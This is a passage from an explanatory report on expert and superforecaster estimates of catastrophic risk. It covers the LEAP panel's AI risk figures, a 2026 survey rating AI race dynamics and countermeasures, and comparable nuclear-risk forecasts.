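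The LEAP experts put the risk from AI by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters explained that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But progress could also be rapid without a race, because AI helps to design its successors. As an illustration, if a race raised the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 50%, and progress was otherwise slow, the risk would rise by about a third, from 4.4% to 6%. The increase would be larger if rivals also skipped safety tests.

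The 30% and 50% in that example are not forecasts. The LEAP panel's 23% for rapid progress by 2030 is the average expert's guess at the share of panellists who will say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best, rather than a plain probability. The institute corrected its report after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out.

Only one estimate deals directly with an AI race. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. One was "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to build AI and release unsafe systems as a result. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. With "pragmatic" countermeasures, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops among the 24 risks.

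These percentages are high partly because the threshold is low. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as a catastrophe, and Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues also left the countermeasures undefined, so some experts may have imagined a treaty and others better testing. The result shows that experts think people can make competition much less dangerous, but not that this requires agreement between nations.

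The nuclear forecasts also suggest that agreements would reduce risk. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought six policies together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and superforecasters put the reduction at 42%. The most popular policy was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. Experts thought it would cut the risk by 25% on its own, but gave it only a 15% chance of being adopted. The median participant thought summits between hostile countries would leave the risk unchanged.
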